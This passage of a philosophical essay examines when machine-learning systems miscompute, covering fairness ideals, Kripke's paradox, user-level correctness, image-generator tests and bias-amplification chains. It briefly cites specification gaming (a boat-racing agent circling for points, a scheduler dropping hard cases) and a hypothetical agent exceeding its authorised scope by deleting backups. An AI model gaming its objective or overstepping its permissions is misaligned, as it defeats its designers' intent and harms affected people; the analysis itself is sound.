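If unqualified people in the unprivileged group averaged 0 instead of 1, both groups would have the same distribution of scores, and a cut-off of 2 would be both fair and as accurate as possible. Dutta and colleagues prove in their second theorem that one can always construct such ideal distributions for the less separable group. The table gives the unprivileged group's error rates under the observed distribution and two possible ideals, the first of which is theirs.

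| Average scores (unqualified, qualified) | Error rate with cut-off 2.5 | Error rate with cut-off 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed: 1 and 4 | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| Ideal of Dutta and colleagues: 0 and 4 | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Another possible ideal: 0.5 and 3.5 | 9.1% | 6.7% |

The fair cut-off of 2 is also the more accurate one when measured against either ideal. But moving from the first row to the second changes only the meaning of "accurate". The institution still accepts 15.9% of the unqualified people who actually apply from this group, and if it is a lender, it still loses money on them. Buda and colleagues cite the theorem when they suggest that the trade-off may be a false myth, but anyone affected by real decisions still faces it.

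The existence of an ideal also proves little about a particular rule. A cut-off of 3 would be the most accurate if the averages were 1 and 5, so one could defend it with the same kind of argument. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal is not unique without further assumptions. They propose choosing the distributions with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the observed ones, provided the resulting rule is fair on the observed data. In the exam example, this favours the ideal in the third row over their own, because its average divergence is 0.125 instead of 0.25. Yet the closest ideal may be unfair when judged by its own distribution. With the third row's scores, the fair cut-off would wrongly reject 6.7% of qualified people in the unprivileged group, still nearly three times the privileged group's rate.

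### What the theorem assumes and who chooses

Most importantly, Dutta and colleagues assume that the labels are true. Their theorem covers an exam that measures qualified people badly, but not records in which qualified people are labelled unqualified. The company whose managers overlooked women has such mislabelled records, so the theorem would not give the company an ideal distribution, though cases like this are a main reason for wanting one. Dutta and colleagues also assume unlimited data, and their main analysis gives each group equal numbers of qualified and unqualified people.

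The rule may also need a different cut-off for each group. US law forbids employers from using different cut-offs on employment tests because of race or sex, so a US employer could not simply adopt the solution in the example.

Somebody must also decide which kind of fairness the ideal distribution should have. Buda and colleagues mention an insurer that charges more for homes in risky places, such as near a volcano. The ideal distribution contains these higher prices if the insurer's designer thinks prices should reflect risk, but a government that wants everyone to share the cost of eruptions would have equal prices in its ideal. Dutta and colleagues say their approach extends to other definitions of fairness, which makes it more widely useful, but someone else must still choose the definition.

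Their third theorem supports a remedy that does not depend on an ideal, which is to collect another piece of information about people in a group. This improves separability exactly when the new information tells the institution something about their qualifications that it could not learn from the existing data. In the example, the institution adds a second measurement on which unqualified people in the unprivileged group average 1 and qualified people average 2. With equal opportunity still in force, the error rate among real applicants falls from 9.1% to 7.3%. The institution has to pay for the extra measurement, and applicants have to spend time on it.

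### Do designers know enough?

An ideal distribution can represent a designer's intention only if that intention can give the system a function. In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), Hurshman questions whether it can for opaque models, whose workings even their developers don't understand. As Manganini reports the argument, it starts from Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas's theory that designers need suitable beliefs about how an artefact performs its function. A clockmaker, for example, can explain how the gears move the hands. Because the developers of a large neural network usually can't explain how its settings produce a label, Hurshman concludes that intentionalism cannot assign functions to such models, and that they have functions only in the evolutionary sense, as a result of training, testing and use.

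He adds that an opaque model's past success is weak evidence that it will work in a new setting, even a slightly different one. Someone who knew that the wolf classifier relied on snow could predict that it would fail in a snow-free zoo. Without that knowledge, its good results on the original photographs would be misleading.

Manganini replies that not all learned models are opaque. A credit model that adds up five weighted facts about an applicant is a learned model, and anyone can read the weights. The objection would therefore apply to only some learned models.

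A conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), answers more directly. It reads Hurshman as denying intended functions to a network's components, not to whole systems, and argues that designers' ignorance of the components does not matter. Its example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans did not know this, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea. Forming the plates was the minerals' function because it contributed to that purpose.

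On this account, a system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A component's function is its contribution to that, whether or not anyone knows about it. If a component normally helps a chatbot answer factual questions by carrying information about dates, it malfunctions when it stops carrying it. A chatbot that people deploy to answer questions has that function even if its developers trained it only to predict the next word. Giving a false birthday can therefore be a malfunction even when the model is well calibrated to its training data.

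The reply seems right about function. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and relieving pain was its function throughout. Designers need some reason to expect a system to work, but tests can provide one. Hurshman's worry about new settings remains, but it is about how confident designers should be that a system will work. They can be uncertain about that and still know exactly what they want it to do.

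### Addition and quaddition

Manganini raises a deeper doubt, about whether designers' intentions are definite enough to settle anything. Her argument adapts a paradox from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic suggests that until now the person meant something else by the plus sign, a function called quaddition:

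x ⊕ y = x + y if both numbers are smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise

If the person meant quaddition, the answer should have been 5. All the earlier sums fit both functions, so they can't show which one the person meant. Remembering a rule such as "count the two heaps together" doesn't help either, because Kripke's sceptic can ask what the person meant by "count". The sceptic concludes that no fact about the person makes it true that they meant addition.

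Manganini applies this to two intentionalist theories of computing, by Primiero and Raymond Turner. Her argument has five steps.

1. A system is correct if it does what its specification requires, and the specification expresses what the designer wants.
2. A specification consists of symbols, which require nothing unless they have a meaning.
3. On these theories, the symbols ultimately get their meaning from what their author meant by them.
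4. If the sceptic is right, no fact makes it true that the author meant one thing rather than another.
5. Therefore no fact settles which function the system ought to compute.

Her example is a pair of traffic lights where two roads cross. The designer wants cars to cross safely and specifies that at all times the northern light or the eastern light is red. This specification requires red lights only if the designer means red by "red". The designer could add a definition, but that would only add more symbols. These theories therefore require the designer not only to want safe traffic but also to mean something definite by the symbols that express this wish. The sceptic attacks this second kind of intention.

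If the argument works, there is nothing to find out about what the designer meant, so more interviews with the designer would not help. This is a stronger conclusion than that we can't find out what the designer meant.

Learned models make the example less strange. A developer could train a network on sums of numbers below 57, and it might then answer 68 + 57 with 5, or any other number, because the training data do not specify the answer for larger numbers. In practice the developer would correct the network and add larger sums to the training data. The sceptic would ask what made 5 wrong before the correction. The new examples show what the developer wants now, but not that the earlier intention already covered this case.

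### What an intentionalist can reply

Kripke considers several candidates for the missing fact. One is that the person grasps the abstract function of addition, but this leaves open what makes it a grasp of addition rather than quaddition. Another is that the person has a mental image, but an image can fit more than one rule. A third is that the person was disposed to answer 125 all along. But people are also disposed to make mistakes with long sums, and this reply would make those mistakes part of what they mean.

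Manganini examines a fourth reply in detail, which comes from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role in the workings of the mind. If the mind is a kind of computer, one could build a machine that follows the same rule as its builder. If the machine adds, the builder must have meant addition. Kripke objects that a real machine gives only finitely many answers before it wears out, so its answers fit many functions besides addition. He also objects that a machine can break down, and nothing in the machine itself distinguishes a breakdown from correct behaviour. A designer might even want to make use of melting wires, and then the melting would not be a malfunction. So we need to know the designer's intention to decide what the machine computes, but the machine was supposed to reveal that intention.

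An intentionalist could also say that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic mental state, one we shouldn't expect to explain in terms of images or dispositions. Kripke thought this left the state mysterious, but many basic things are hard to explain in other terms, so the reply is not hopeless.

Manganini accepts the fourth step of her argument for the sake of discussion, without defending it again, so an intentionalist who rejects Kripke's premise can reject her conclusion. She follows Kripke's solution, which bases talk of meaning on agreement within a community. For computing systems, she looks to agreement among their users.

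The paradox also gives no reason to prefer a different reference, because it is a problem for every standard that people state in words. If no fact settles what a designer means by "wolf", no fact settles what the people who labelled the photographs meant by it either. A comparison with the real world also depends on what the word means, since someone has to say which animals count as wolves.

A more pressing difficulty is that the designer's intention may have ordinary gaps. The designer of the face classifier may never have thought about men with feminine features. Even someone who isn't a sceptic about meaning can doubt that the designer had already decided what the system should do with them.

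### When a system meets its objective but not the intention

Training a system usually requires a numerical objective, which may leave out part of what the designer wants. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. The researchers wanted it to win races, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course rather than for finishing. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

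Suppose a clinic wants patients to be seen sooner, and uses a scheduling system to minimise the average wait of the patients it books. At present, 90 patients with simple problems wait 10 days each and 10 with complicated problems wait 60 days each, so the average is 15 days. If the system stops booking patients with complicated problems, the average falls to 10 days, but nobody is seen sooner and ten people are no longer seen at all.

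In both cases, a tester who took the objective as the reference would find excellent performance. The designers can see the failure because they wanted something the objective left out. They can add a penalty for leaving patients unbooked, but they may learn that they need one only after the system has done so.

This also makes the intention hard to use as a test. Designers who state their intention only after seeing the results can excuse almost any result. Manganini mentions phones and televisions that makers design to fail early so that customers buy replacements. If the designer's intention is the only reference, such a phone works correctly when it fails early, though its buyer would disagree.

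### Intentions written down for language models

Some developers of language models now publish in advance how they intend their models to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude models. These texts cover, for example, when a model should refuse a request and how it should treat a user's opinions. They are specifications in the ordinary sense, so some learned models now have one. But unlike the specification of the factorial program, they don't determine a correct output for each input, and whether an output is correct often depends on how one interprets the text.

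*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tests how well such texts guide behaviour. The researchers generated over 300,000 scenarios that force a model to put one value ahead of another, and analysed the responses of twelve leading language models. Responses violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where the models disagreed strongly with one another.

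Some of the trouble came from principles in the text that contradicted one another. Suppose a specification says both "assume that users mean well" and "never give information that could help someone cause serious harm", and a user asks which household cleaners produce a poisonous gas when mixed. The first principle favours a full answer, because most people who ask this want to avoid an accident. The second forbids it, because the same answer could help a poisoner. No response satisfies both principles as written. In the older taxonomy of errors, this is a fault at the level of the specification, and retraining the model would not fix it.

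The study found two further weaknesses. The specifications were sometimes not detailed enough to distinguish better responses from worse ones, so a poor answer could comply as fully as a good one. Other passages were ambiguous, which led models to behave inconsistently. Model families also differed systematically in which values they prioritized, even when their training objectives were similar. The researchers regard these differences as implicit character traits. Evidently, other parts of a model's training determine its behavior where the specification leaves a choice open.

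The factor of 5 to 13 is a ratio, so we can't infer from it alone how often models break their specifications. If they did so in 1% of the scenarios on which they agreed, they would do so in 5% to 13% of those on which they disagreed most. The scenarios were also designed to create conflicts, which are presumably rarer in ordinary conversations. Disagreement can help identify passages that need work, but models with similar training may agree on an unclear passage because they all misread it in the same way.

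The researchers recommend that developers clarify their specifications where models disagree most. This is a sensible use of the results because it lets developers find gaps in their intentions before users do, and makes them decide what they had avoided deciding. In the cleaners example, developers might let the model name dangerous combinations but not explain how to produce more gas. Each clarification will have its own unclear cases, though probably fewer people will encounter them.

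### Acting on a written standard

A written standard matters more if a developer is willing to act on a bad result. Suppose a developer is about to release an agent, a model that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer. In internal tests, the agent does not reliably stay within its authorised scope, so the developer shelves it.

This standard differs from accuracy because the agent might complete every task and still fail by doing things nobody allowed along the way. The older theory of correctness also covers such failures, since a correct program must do no more than its specification requires. Neither the training data nor the facts about the world determine what an agent is allowed to do, so someone has to decide. In this example, the developer judges its own model against such a limit and abandons a planned release.

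Outsiders could not tell from the decision alone how strict the standard was. "Reliably" implies a threshold, and the right one depends on how widely people would use the model. An agent that exceeded its authority in one task out of 1,000 might seem dependable in a small trial, but it would do so about 1,000 times a day if it ran a million daily tasks. The harm would also vary, from opening an irrelevant file to deleting a company's backups.

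The developer cannot define the authorised scope alone. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder has allowed it to move files and perhaps delete duplicates, but a colleague who shares the folder may have allowed neither.

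## Do users' purposes count as well?

The colleague who shares the folder neither built the agent nor gave it a task, but she has good reason to complain if it deletes her files. In *A Pragmatic Theory of Computational Artefacts*, Buda and Primiero (2023) hold that what a system should do depends on everyone who designs, runs or uses it. They call each party or component whose requirements matter a "user level".

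Buda and Primiero's list includes designers, developers, owners, publishers, policy makers and end users. It also includes compilers, operating systems and the machine itself, because these help determine what a program does. They give the example of an online challenge to write a single program that returns 1 in one programming language, 2 in another, and so on. Contributors had reached 377 languages by the time of the paper. The number this program should return depends on which language it is run in.

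Buda and Primiero call an artefact pragmatically correct exactly when the demands at all its user levels converge, including the ways each level uses it. There is still a specification, but it includes everyone's demands, not only the designer's.

Counting users' purposes makes sense of programs meant to give unpredictable results. In an experimental language called Entropy, data decay a little each time a program reads them, so a program that should print "Hello World" may print "Eello Qorld". Buda and Primiero point out that such programs fail the older tests of correctness, yet anyone who chooses Entropy presumably wants the decay. Similarly, someone who asks an image generator for several pictures probably wants them to differ.

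Buda and Primiero also count laws and company policies as demands. They imagine an app that gathers a person's messages from several services. People have built such apps, but many firms have since removed the interfaces that let other software read messages on their services. A privacy law that forbids the app to read certain messages seems to affect what the app should do. But a firm that merely blocks access may stop the app from working without making it incorrect.

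### From odd use to product feature

Users can also change what a system is for. Buda and Primiero describe four stages in which this happens, drawn from Houkes and Vermaas's theory of artefacts, and illustrate them with a spreadsheet.

- Idiosyncratic use: one person makes the cells square and colours them in to create a picture.
- Innovative use: the person shows the method to others, who start using it too.
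- Expert redesign: a graphic designer publishes picture templates, and a programmer writes macros, small programs that run inside the spreadsheet, to fill cells with colour gradients.
- Product design: the spreadsheet's makers notice and build the feature into the next version.

Buda and colleagues apply the same stages to two real cases from 2000. Tatsuo Horiuchi, who had just retired, wanted to paint without paying for canvases or graphics software. He found he could make elaborate pictures with the line and fill tools in Excel. Excel's developers later promoted his technique and released better drawing tools.

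In the same year Onel de Guzman, a 23-year-old in Manila who could not afford an internet connection, wrote a program to steal passwords. It spread as an email attachment that looked like a love letter, under the subject line "ILOVEYOU". When someone opened the attachment, the program replaced files on the computer and sent itself to everyone in the person's Outlook address book. It affected about 10% of computers connected to the internet, and other people released more than 25 variants. Here too the makers of the software responded with a new version, but this one blocked macros downloaded from the internet by default. (ILOVEYOU itself was a script that Windows ran, rather than a macro inside a document.)

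The older theory classifies both cases as incorrect uses with side effects, because neither use was in the specification. Buda and colleagues think this misses an obvious difference between the two cases. They say a pragmatic miscomputation occurs only when an artefact allows a use that its specification explicitly disallows, not just one that nobody foresaw. Excel art was therefore never a miscomputation, while running a program like ILOVEYOU became one once the specification ruled it out.

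The word "became" is awkward, though. No specification excluded the original virus when it spread, so on this definition the infected computers were not miscomputing. Similarly, prosecutors had to drop the charges against de Guzman because the Philippines did not yet have a law against what he had done. It may be fair not to punish someone under a rule that didn't exist, but the victims' computers had gone just as badly wrong as they would have if the rule had existed.

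The same problem arises with agents. Suppose an agent deletes a company's backups to free up space, which nobody had thought to forbid. This is a malfunction under the older theory, because a correct program does nothing beyond its specification, but not under the pragmatic definition, at least the first time. Buda and Primiero describe their approach as "largely permissive" and see a risk that it will accept malfunctions as correct. Developers could close much of the gap with a general prohibition, such as "take no action that the task does not require", which also covers actions they did not foresee.

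### Do engineers control what software does?

Buda and colleagues developed their account partly in response to a criticism of Floridi and colleagues, who trace every software failure to the hardware or to a design error. In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, De Haas and Houkes (2025) argue that this view presupposes complete control and self-containedness. Complete control means that engineers determine a machine's behaviour through the software they write. Self-containedness means that the software is a complete unit whose behaviour depends on nothing else.

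De Haas and Houkes reject both. Software has become too complex for any technique to reliably find every fault, and many other people and programs help create and run it. They conclude that a program's performance can vary, often for the worse, without any hardware failure or design error.

The point about complexity does not establish this conclusion by itself. The engineers may be excused for missing a fault that nobody could have found, but it is still a design fault. The point about other people and programs is stronger. Suppose two programs work perfectly alone, and each stores its settings in a file called "config". If someone installs both in the same folder, one overwrites the other's settings. Either designer could have chosen a different name, but neither violated a specification.

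The *EVE Online* update is a less clear case. According to Gamepressure's *Rest in pieces, operating system*, the installer should have deleted the boot.ini file in the game's folder but instead deleted the one in the main system directory. Windows Vista did not use this file, so the same update could disable one computer and leave another unharmed. This supports the claim that the engineers' code alone did not determine the result. But a defender of the older account can answer that the instruction to delete the wrong file was an error on every computer, even where it did no damage.

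Buda and colleagues agree that engineers lack complete control but don't think admitting this is enough. Their complaint that de Haas and Houkes merely shift the blame to the engineers of Windows may be a little unfair, since de Haas (2025) writes in *Can't software malfunction?*, a short summary of the paper, that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why, or who could have anticipated it.

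Buda and colleagues respond by rejecting the idea that the specification alone sets the standard. This goes further than the criticism requires. De Haas and Houkes show that many parties affect what software does, but this doesn't mean that all of them help determine what it should do. A thief who steals a server affects its performance but gains no right to set its purpose. The user-level theory therefore needs a separate argument for its claim about standards.

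### Training as a series of uses

Buda and colleagues describe the training of a neural network with the same four stages. At first the network's settings are random, and its outputs are idiosyncratic because hardly any are what the designer wants. As the training engine adjusts the settings, the outputs become more consistent and "innovative" ones appear. Developers then tune the hyperparameters, for example by searching for the best number of layers. This tuning corresponds to expert redesign. The system reaches product design when it comes close enough to the performance the designer intended. Feedback from end users can start the process again.

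The comparison is useful in presenting the bad outputs of early training as necessary steps towards a better system, since it would be odd to call each of them a failure. It is otherwise loose. Horiuchi had a purpose of his own, and his success changed what Excel's makers wanted their program to do, whereas the random outputs of an untrained network serve nobody's purpose. The developers also choose the loss function before training starts, and the engine applies it throughout, so the standard for the outputs does not change during training.

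Feedback after release is more like the Excel case. Suppose a company trains a model to translate letters, and many customers start using it to put legal letters into plain language. If the company then retrains the model on their ratings, the customers have changed what the system should do. In ordinary training, the designer still decides when to stop, based on what they intend the system to do.

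### A way out of the paradox about intentions

Manganini favours the user-level theory for a different reason. She wants to avoid the rule-following argument's conclusion that no fact settles what designers mean by their specifications, and so no fact settles what their systems should compute.

Like Kripke, she relies on agreement within a community instead of looking for the missing fact. For computing systems, that agreement comes from the convergence of users. In her traffic-light example, we could say that the system works correctly because drivers, engineers and police officers agree in practice about when a light is red and how to respond. The designer's wish for safe traffic still matters, but the theory no longer relies on a private mental act that attaches the word "red" to the colour.

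Another advantage of including more people is that a theory based on all users can account for complaints that the designer's intention does not cover. Manganini notes that the designer in her example wanted vehicles to cross safely and did not consider pedestrians. A pedestrian who finds that the lights never leave enough time to cross has such a complaint.

This solution works best where people already agree, as they do about which lights are red and, nearly always, about which objects are knives. They agree much less about which pictures are violent, which loan decisions are fair and which faces are masculine. For such words, the convergence that was supposed to replace the designer's meaning may not exist. If so, the theory cannot be used to decide whether a learned system has failed in the cases where people most often dispute it.

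### Spoons, forks and knives

For learned systems, Buda and colleagues define two more kinds of miscomputation. An implementation miscomputation occurs when a lower user level, such as the training sample or the learned model, carries out the designer's intentions badly, judged against the ideal distribution "and/or" the ground truth. An instruction miscomputation occurs when the output conflicts with the end user's instructions and/or "informational states", which presumably means what the user knows or believes.

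They illustrate both with Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 models. They ran 64 tests between August 2024 and May 2025 and show four pictures for each of four prompts.

| Prompt | Pictures displayed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A person holding a spoon | Photorealistic people of mixed gender and race | Correct |
| A person holding a fork | Photorealistic people of mixed gender and race | Correct |
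| A person holding a knife | Cartoonish male characters with wooden spoons, one of them a tomato | Implementation miscomputation (unfair and inaccurate) and instruction miscomputation |
| A person holding a knife in the kitchen | Photorealistic people, with unequal numbers of men and women | Implementation miscomputation (unfair) |

The best supported of these verdicts is that the generator failed to follow the instruction. The user asked for a knife, and none of the four pictures shows one. If the generator left out the knife only 5% of the time, independently for each picture, all four would lack one about six times in a million.

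The evidence about gender is much weaker. A generator that drew men and women equally often would produce four male characters 6.25% of the time, so one row can't establish a skewed distribution. This figure assumes that the pictures are independent. If the service rewrites a prompt once and draws all four pictures from the new version, the row is closer to a single observation. The uneven row for the kitchen is even weaker evidence, because most sets of four are uneven by chance.

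Buda and colleagues say that their tests always gave comparable results, but they don't report how many tests they ran for each prompt or what each one showed. Without those details, it is hard to judge whether chance could explain the results. Suppose 16 of the 64 tests used the knife prompt, each producing a row of four pictures. An unbiased generator would have about a 64% chance of producing at least one all-male row, which the researchers could then have chosen to display. But if all 16 rows were all male, chance would be an extremely implausible explanation, since even two such rows out of two would have a probability of only 0.4%.

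The favourable verdicts have the same weakness. Roughly one person in ten is left-handed, and the eight pictures displayed for the spoon and fork prompts are too few to check whether the generator matches that share. Even if one of the eight showed a left-handed person, the 95% confidence interval for the generator's true share would be from under 1% to over 50%.

They also say at first that the kitchen pictures show an acceptable amount of racial and gender fairness, but later classify them as an implementation miscomputation because men and women are not equally represented. They do not state a threshold for acceptable fairness, and both judgments could be reasonable under different thresholds.

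Buda and colleagues suggest that automatic bias mitigation caused the strange knife pictures. In their explanation, the service changes its output to prevent violent or racially biased images, and adding "in the kitchen" makes the change unnecessary because it suggests cooking. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The word "kitchen" may instead have led the model towards the many photographs of cooks in its training data. An outsider could compare other objects that people associate with violence, such as a hammer, with equally unusual objects without that association. Running the same prompts with the mitigation turned off would be a more decisive test, but only the company could do that.

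### When demands conflict

Whether the system performed as intended also depends on why it drew a wooden spoon instead of a knife. If Microsoft's software removed the knife to prevent violent pictures, it violated the user's instruction but carried out at least one of its designers' intentions.

Implementation miscomputation still depends on the designer's intentions, even though Buda and colleagues wanted the designer to no longer be the sole authority. They could answer that the designer is now one user among several, and that end users have their own definition of miscomputation. That is fair, but it leaves out people who are neither designers nor end users. For example, a loan applicant doesn't design or instruct the lender's model, and a man whose photograph is labelled by a face classifier doesn't design or instruct the classifier. Buda and Primiero allow for new user levels, so the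 natural fix is to add one for the people a system's outputs are about.

The "and/or" in the definition causes a separate problem. Suppose 10% of engineers are women, and the designer of an image generator wants half the engineers in its pictures to be women. With a threshold of 0.10, a share between 40% and 60% is close enough to the ideal, and a share between 0% and 20% is close enough to the world. If a departure from either reference counts as a miscomputation, every share fails. If only a departure from both counts, the generator passes with 10% or 50% women but fails with 30%, which is halfway between the two.

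The best reply is that Buda and colleagues attach each reference to a purpose, the ideal to fairness and the ground truth to accuracy. The generator would then get two verdicts. If half the engineers it generated were women, for example, it would be fair but inaccurate. Two verdicts are clearer than one, but the designer still has to decide which matters more before releasing the generator.

The definition of instruction miscomputation has a similar difficulty, because it can count an output as a miscomputation for conflicting with what the user believes. Someone who believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon might ask a chatbot how wide it looks from there. The right answer is that nobody can see it from the Moon. Read literally, the definition makes this answer a miscomputation, which the chatbot could avoid by agreeing with the user's mistake. Buda and colleagues could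 solve this problem by counting only conflicts with what the user knows.

A more general worry is that users' demands may never converge. If pragmatic correctness requires them all to agree, one hostile user is enough to prevent that agreement. De Guzman, for example, was also a Windows user, and he wanted Windows to run a program that other users would have wanted it to block.

Buda and Primiero can reply that de Guzman's demand is excluded once the specification forbids it. People's purposes can also converge when they want different things, as long as some output satisfies them all. A picture of a cook slicing carrots, for instance, would satisfy both a user who asks for a knife and a company that forbids violence. Manganini speaks of "contextual convergence", which suggests that people need to agree only about a particular setting. A publisher of cookery books and a primary school could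 then use the same generator under different rules.

Buda and colleagues also accept that a learned system can approach correctness but never reach it. They ask that its predictions be consistent and coherent with the data and knowledge at all user levels. Manganini goes further and describes fairness as ongoing repair rather than a property that designers build in once. Her thesis develops a logic for correcting a prediction without retraining the model when some of the information about a person is unreliable. On this view, it still makes sense to talk about correctness when users conflict, and the conflict is a reason to keep adjusting the system.

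None of these replies helps when no output can satisfy everyone. If a user asks for a realistic picture of a stabbing and the company forbids such pictures, someone must decide whose demand prevails. The four stages do not settle this. Excel art and the ILOVEYOU virus both began as unplanned uses, spread, and attracted experts who improved them. They developed differently only once the software's makers welcomed the art and blocked the virus. The makers had good reason to block the virus, which harmed people who had not agreed to it, but that reason comes from ethics and law rather than from how the use developed.

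Buda and colleagues recognise the question of authority and leave it for future work. *Software that Meets Its Intent* (2016) recommends using ethical considerations to resolve conflicts between intentions for software, which is sensible but does not say whose ethical judgment to follow. Some developers publish a ranking of whose instructions take priority. In its Model Spec, OpenAI puts its own rules first, then the instructions of companies that build products on its models, then those of end users. A published ranking makes decisions more predictable and lets outsiders criticise the order, including OpenAI's decision to put itself first.

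A user's demand can affect how a system should respond even when another demand outweighs it. Microsoft may be entitled to forbid pictures of knives, but this does not justify giving the user a picture of a tomato with a wooden spoon and no explanation. An open refusal would have enforced the same rule and let the user try a different prompt.

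## How do departures build up from the world to the output?

When Bing Image Creator drew a tomato with a wooden spoon instead of a person holding a knife, the error could have arisen at several points. The training pictures may have included few people with knives, the model may have learned those pictures badly, or a filter may have altered the prompt. Buda and colleagues call this kind of series a miscomputation chain. It starts with a distribution in the real world. The training sample approximates the world, the learned model approximates the sample, and the outputs then reach a user who has their own purposes. If the world differs from what the designer wants, the chain starts one link earlier, with the designer's ideal distribution. They write that the distance from the reference can increase at each link.

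*Bias Amplification Chains in ML-based Systems with an Application to Credit Scoring* (Buda, Coraglia and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to unfairness. In an image generator, society's prejudices first enter the training set through the captions people write. The model may strengthen them during training, for example because it is overconfident. Users' prompts then differ from the captions, which can skew the pictures further, and attempts to correct the bias sometimes worsen it. Other machine-learning systems usually make these corrections, so the chain can become a loop, according to *Algorithmic Bias*, a web page by LUCI Lab, the Milan research group behind this work.

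### The link between the world and the intention

The first link in the chain is the hardest to make sense of, because Buda and colleagues use the letter F for two different things. In the chain's formulas, the ground truth approximates F, the function the designer intended. Earlier in the same paper, F is the part of the true answer that depends on the input, which is a fact about the world.

If the designer wants accurate predictions, the intention is to match the world. The first link then has a distance of zero, and we can leave it out.

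If the designer wants fairness, the link measures a real difference, but "approximates" is the wrong word for it. Suppose again that 10% of engineers are women and the designer of an image generator wants women in half its pictures of engineers. The distance between the world and the ideal is 0.40. This distance is not an error by any part of the system, because nobody set up the engineering profession to match the designer's wishes. If the designer instead wanted the pictures to match the profession, the distance would be zero.

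A tester who wants the ideal can't treat every departure along the chain as a fault. If the sample contains 10% women and the model reproduces that share exactly, every link after the first has a distance of zero, but the pictures are still 0.40 from the ideal. To reach the ideal, some later step has to depart from the one before it by 0.40.

Buda and colleagues also say that the random error ε can increase at each step, but random error accounts for only some departures. The developers of the face classifier, for example, left out untypical faces because of how they collected photographs, and collecting more the same way would not have helped.

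### When distances cancel

The distance from the reference can grow or shrink at each link. Suppose 30% of people in the world have some trait, such as grey hair, and the share is 34% in the training sample and 29% in the output. The total variation distance is 0.04 from the world to the sample and 0.05 from the sample to the output, but only 0.01 from the world to the output, because the two departures are in opposite directions.

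Total variation satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that a route through an intermediate point is never shorter than the direct one. This gives an upper limit for the whole chain:

d(world, output) ≤ d(world, sample) + d(sample, output)

Applying the same inequality to the other two sides of the triangle gives a lower limit:

d(world, output) ≥ |d(world, sample) − d(sample, output)|

With links of 0.04 and 0.05, the total distance from the world to the output must be between 0.01 and 0.09. The trait example is at the lower limit, and an output share of 39% would put it at the upper limit.

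| World | Sample | Output | World to sample | Sample to output | World to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 29% | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 34% | 39% | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

With a threshold of 0.05, both links in the second row pass, but the system as a whole fails. A longer chain can exceed the threshold by more, since four links of 0.05 each can add up to 0.20. To guarantee 0.05 overall by testing only the four links, a developer would have to keep their average at or below 0.0125.

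With a threshold of 0.03, both links in the first row fail, but the system as a whole passes. A developer who tested only the output would miss both faults, which testing each link would reveal. If the developer later collects a better sample, with a share of exactly 30%, and the model still lowers the share by five percentage points, the output falls to 25% and its distance from the world rises from 0.01 to 0.05. Correcting one fault makes the result worse because the two faults had been offsetting each other.

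The triangle inequality is also useful when the true reference is unknown. *Data Distribution Valuation* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies buyers who compare data from several vendors without knowing the true distribution. It uses a mixture of the vendors' data in place of the true distribution and proves a bound on the resulting error. The proof requires a measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, which is one reason the paper rejects the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

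### Why the limits fail for Kullback-Leibler divergence

In the second row of the table, the divergence (using natural logarithms) is 0.0036 from the world to the sample and 0.0053 from the sample to the output. The divergence from the world to the output is 0.0176, almost twice their sum. For small differences, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap between the shares. Two steps in the same direction therefore produce a total divergence greater than the sum of their separate divergences, much as 9² is more than 4² + 5².

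The divergence from the world to the output can exceed the sum of the divergences at each step by any amount. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 50% in the world, 1% in the sample and one in a billion in the output. The divergence is 1.61 from world to sample and 0.15 from sample to output, but 9.67 from world to output.

The lower limit fails too. If the share is 30% in the world, 34% in the sample and exactly 30% in the output, the divergence from the world to the output is zero. The lower limit then requires the divergences of the two links to be equal, but they are 0.00364 and 0.00372, because divergence depends on the direction of measurement.

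A tester who has only the divergences for the links can still get a valid limit on the whole distance by first converting them to limits on total variation distance, which can be added. By Pinsker's inequality, the divergences of 0.0036 and 0.0053 imply total variation distances of at most 0.043 and 0.052, so the whole distance is at most about 0.095. The actual distance is 0.09.

### BRIO

BRIO is a tool for detecting bias, named after a University of Milan project on bias, risk and opacity in AI. It is based on TPTND, the calculus that tests observed frequencies against a reference, and like TPTND it needs no access to a model's inner workings. *BRIOxAlkemy* (Coraglia, D'Asaro et al., 2023) presented the first version, built with the company Alkemy. The user uploads a table with each person's attributes and the model's output in one row, marks an attribute such as gender as sensitive, and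 chooses a distance and a threshold.

The tool offers two comparisons. FreqVsRef compares how often each group gets each output with a reference distribution that the user supplies. For example, a bank could require its model to label 70% of every age group "likely to repay". FreqVsFreq compares these frequencies between groups, such as men and women, without a reference distribution.

FreqVsRef uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence D from the reference to the observed frequencies, because the reference is the standard. BRIO converts D to 1 − e⁻ᴰ, which lies between 0 and 1 even if D is infinite. In FreqVsFreq neither group is the standard, so the user chooses between two symmetric measures, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and total variation. The 2023 paper defines total variation as the largest difference in the probability of any single output, and wrongly equates this with half the sum of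 all the differences. The two are equal for yes-or-no outputs, but for the loaded die described earlier the largest difference is 0.05 and half the sum is 0.15.

When an attribute has more than two groups, FreqVsFreq compares every pair and reports the largest, smallest or average distance. An average can hide a group that the model treats differently from the rest. If three of four age groups get identical treatment and the fourth is 0.06 away from each, the average over the six pairs is only 0.03.

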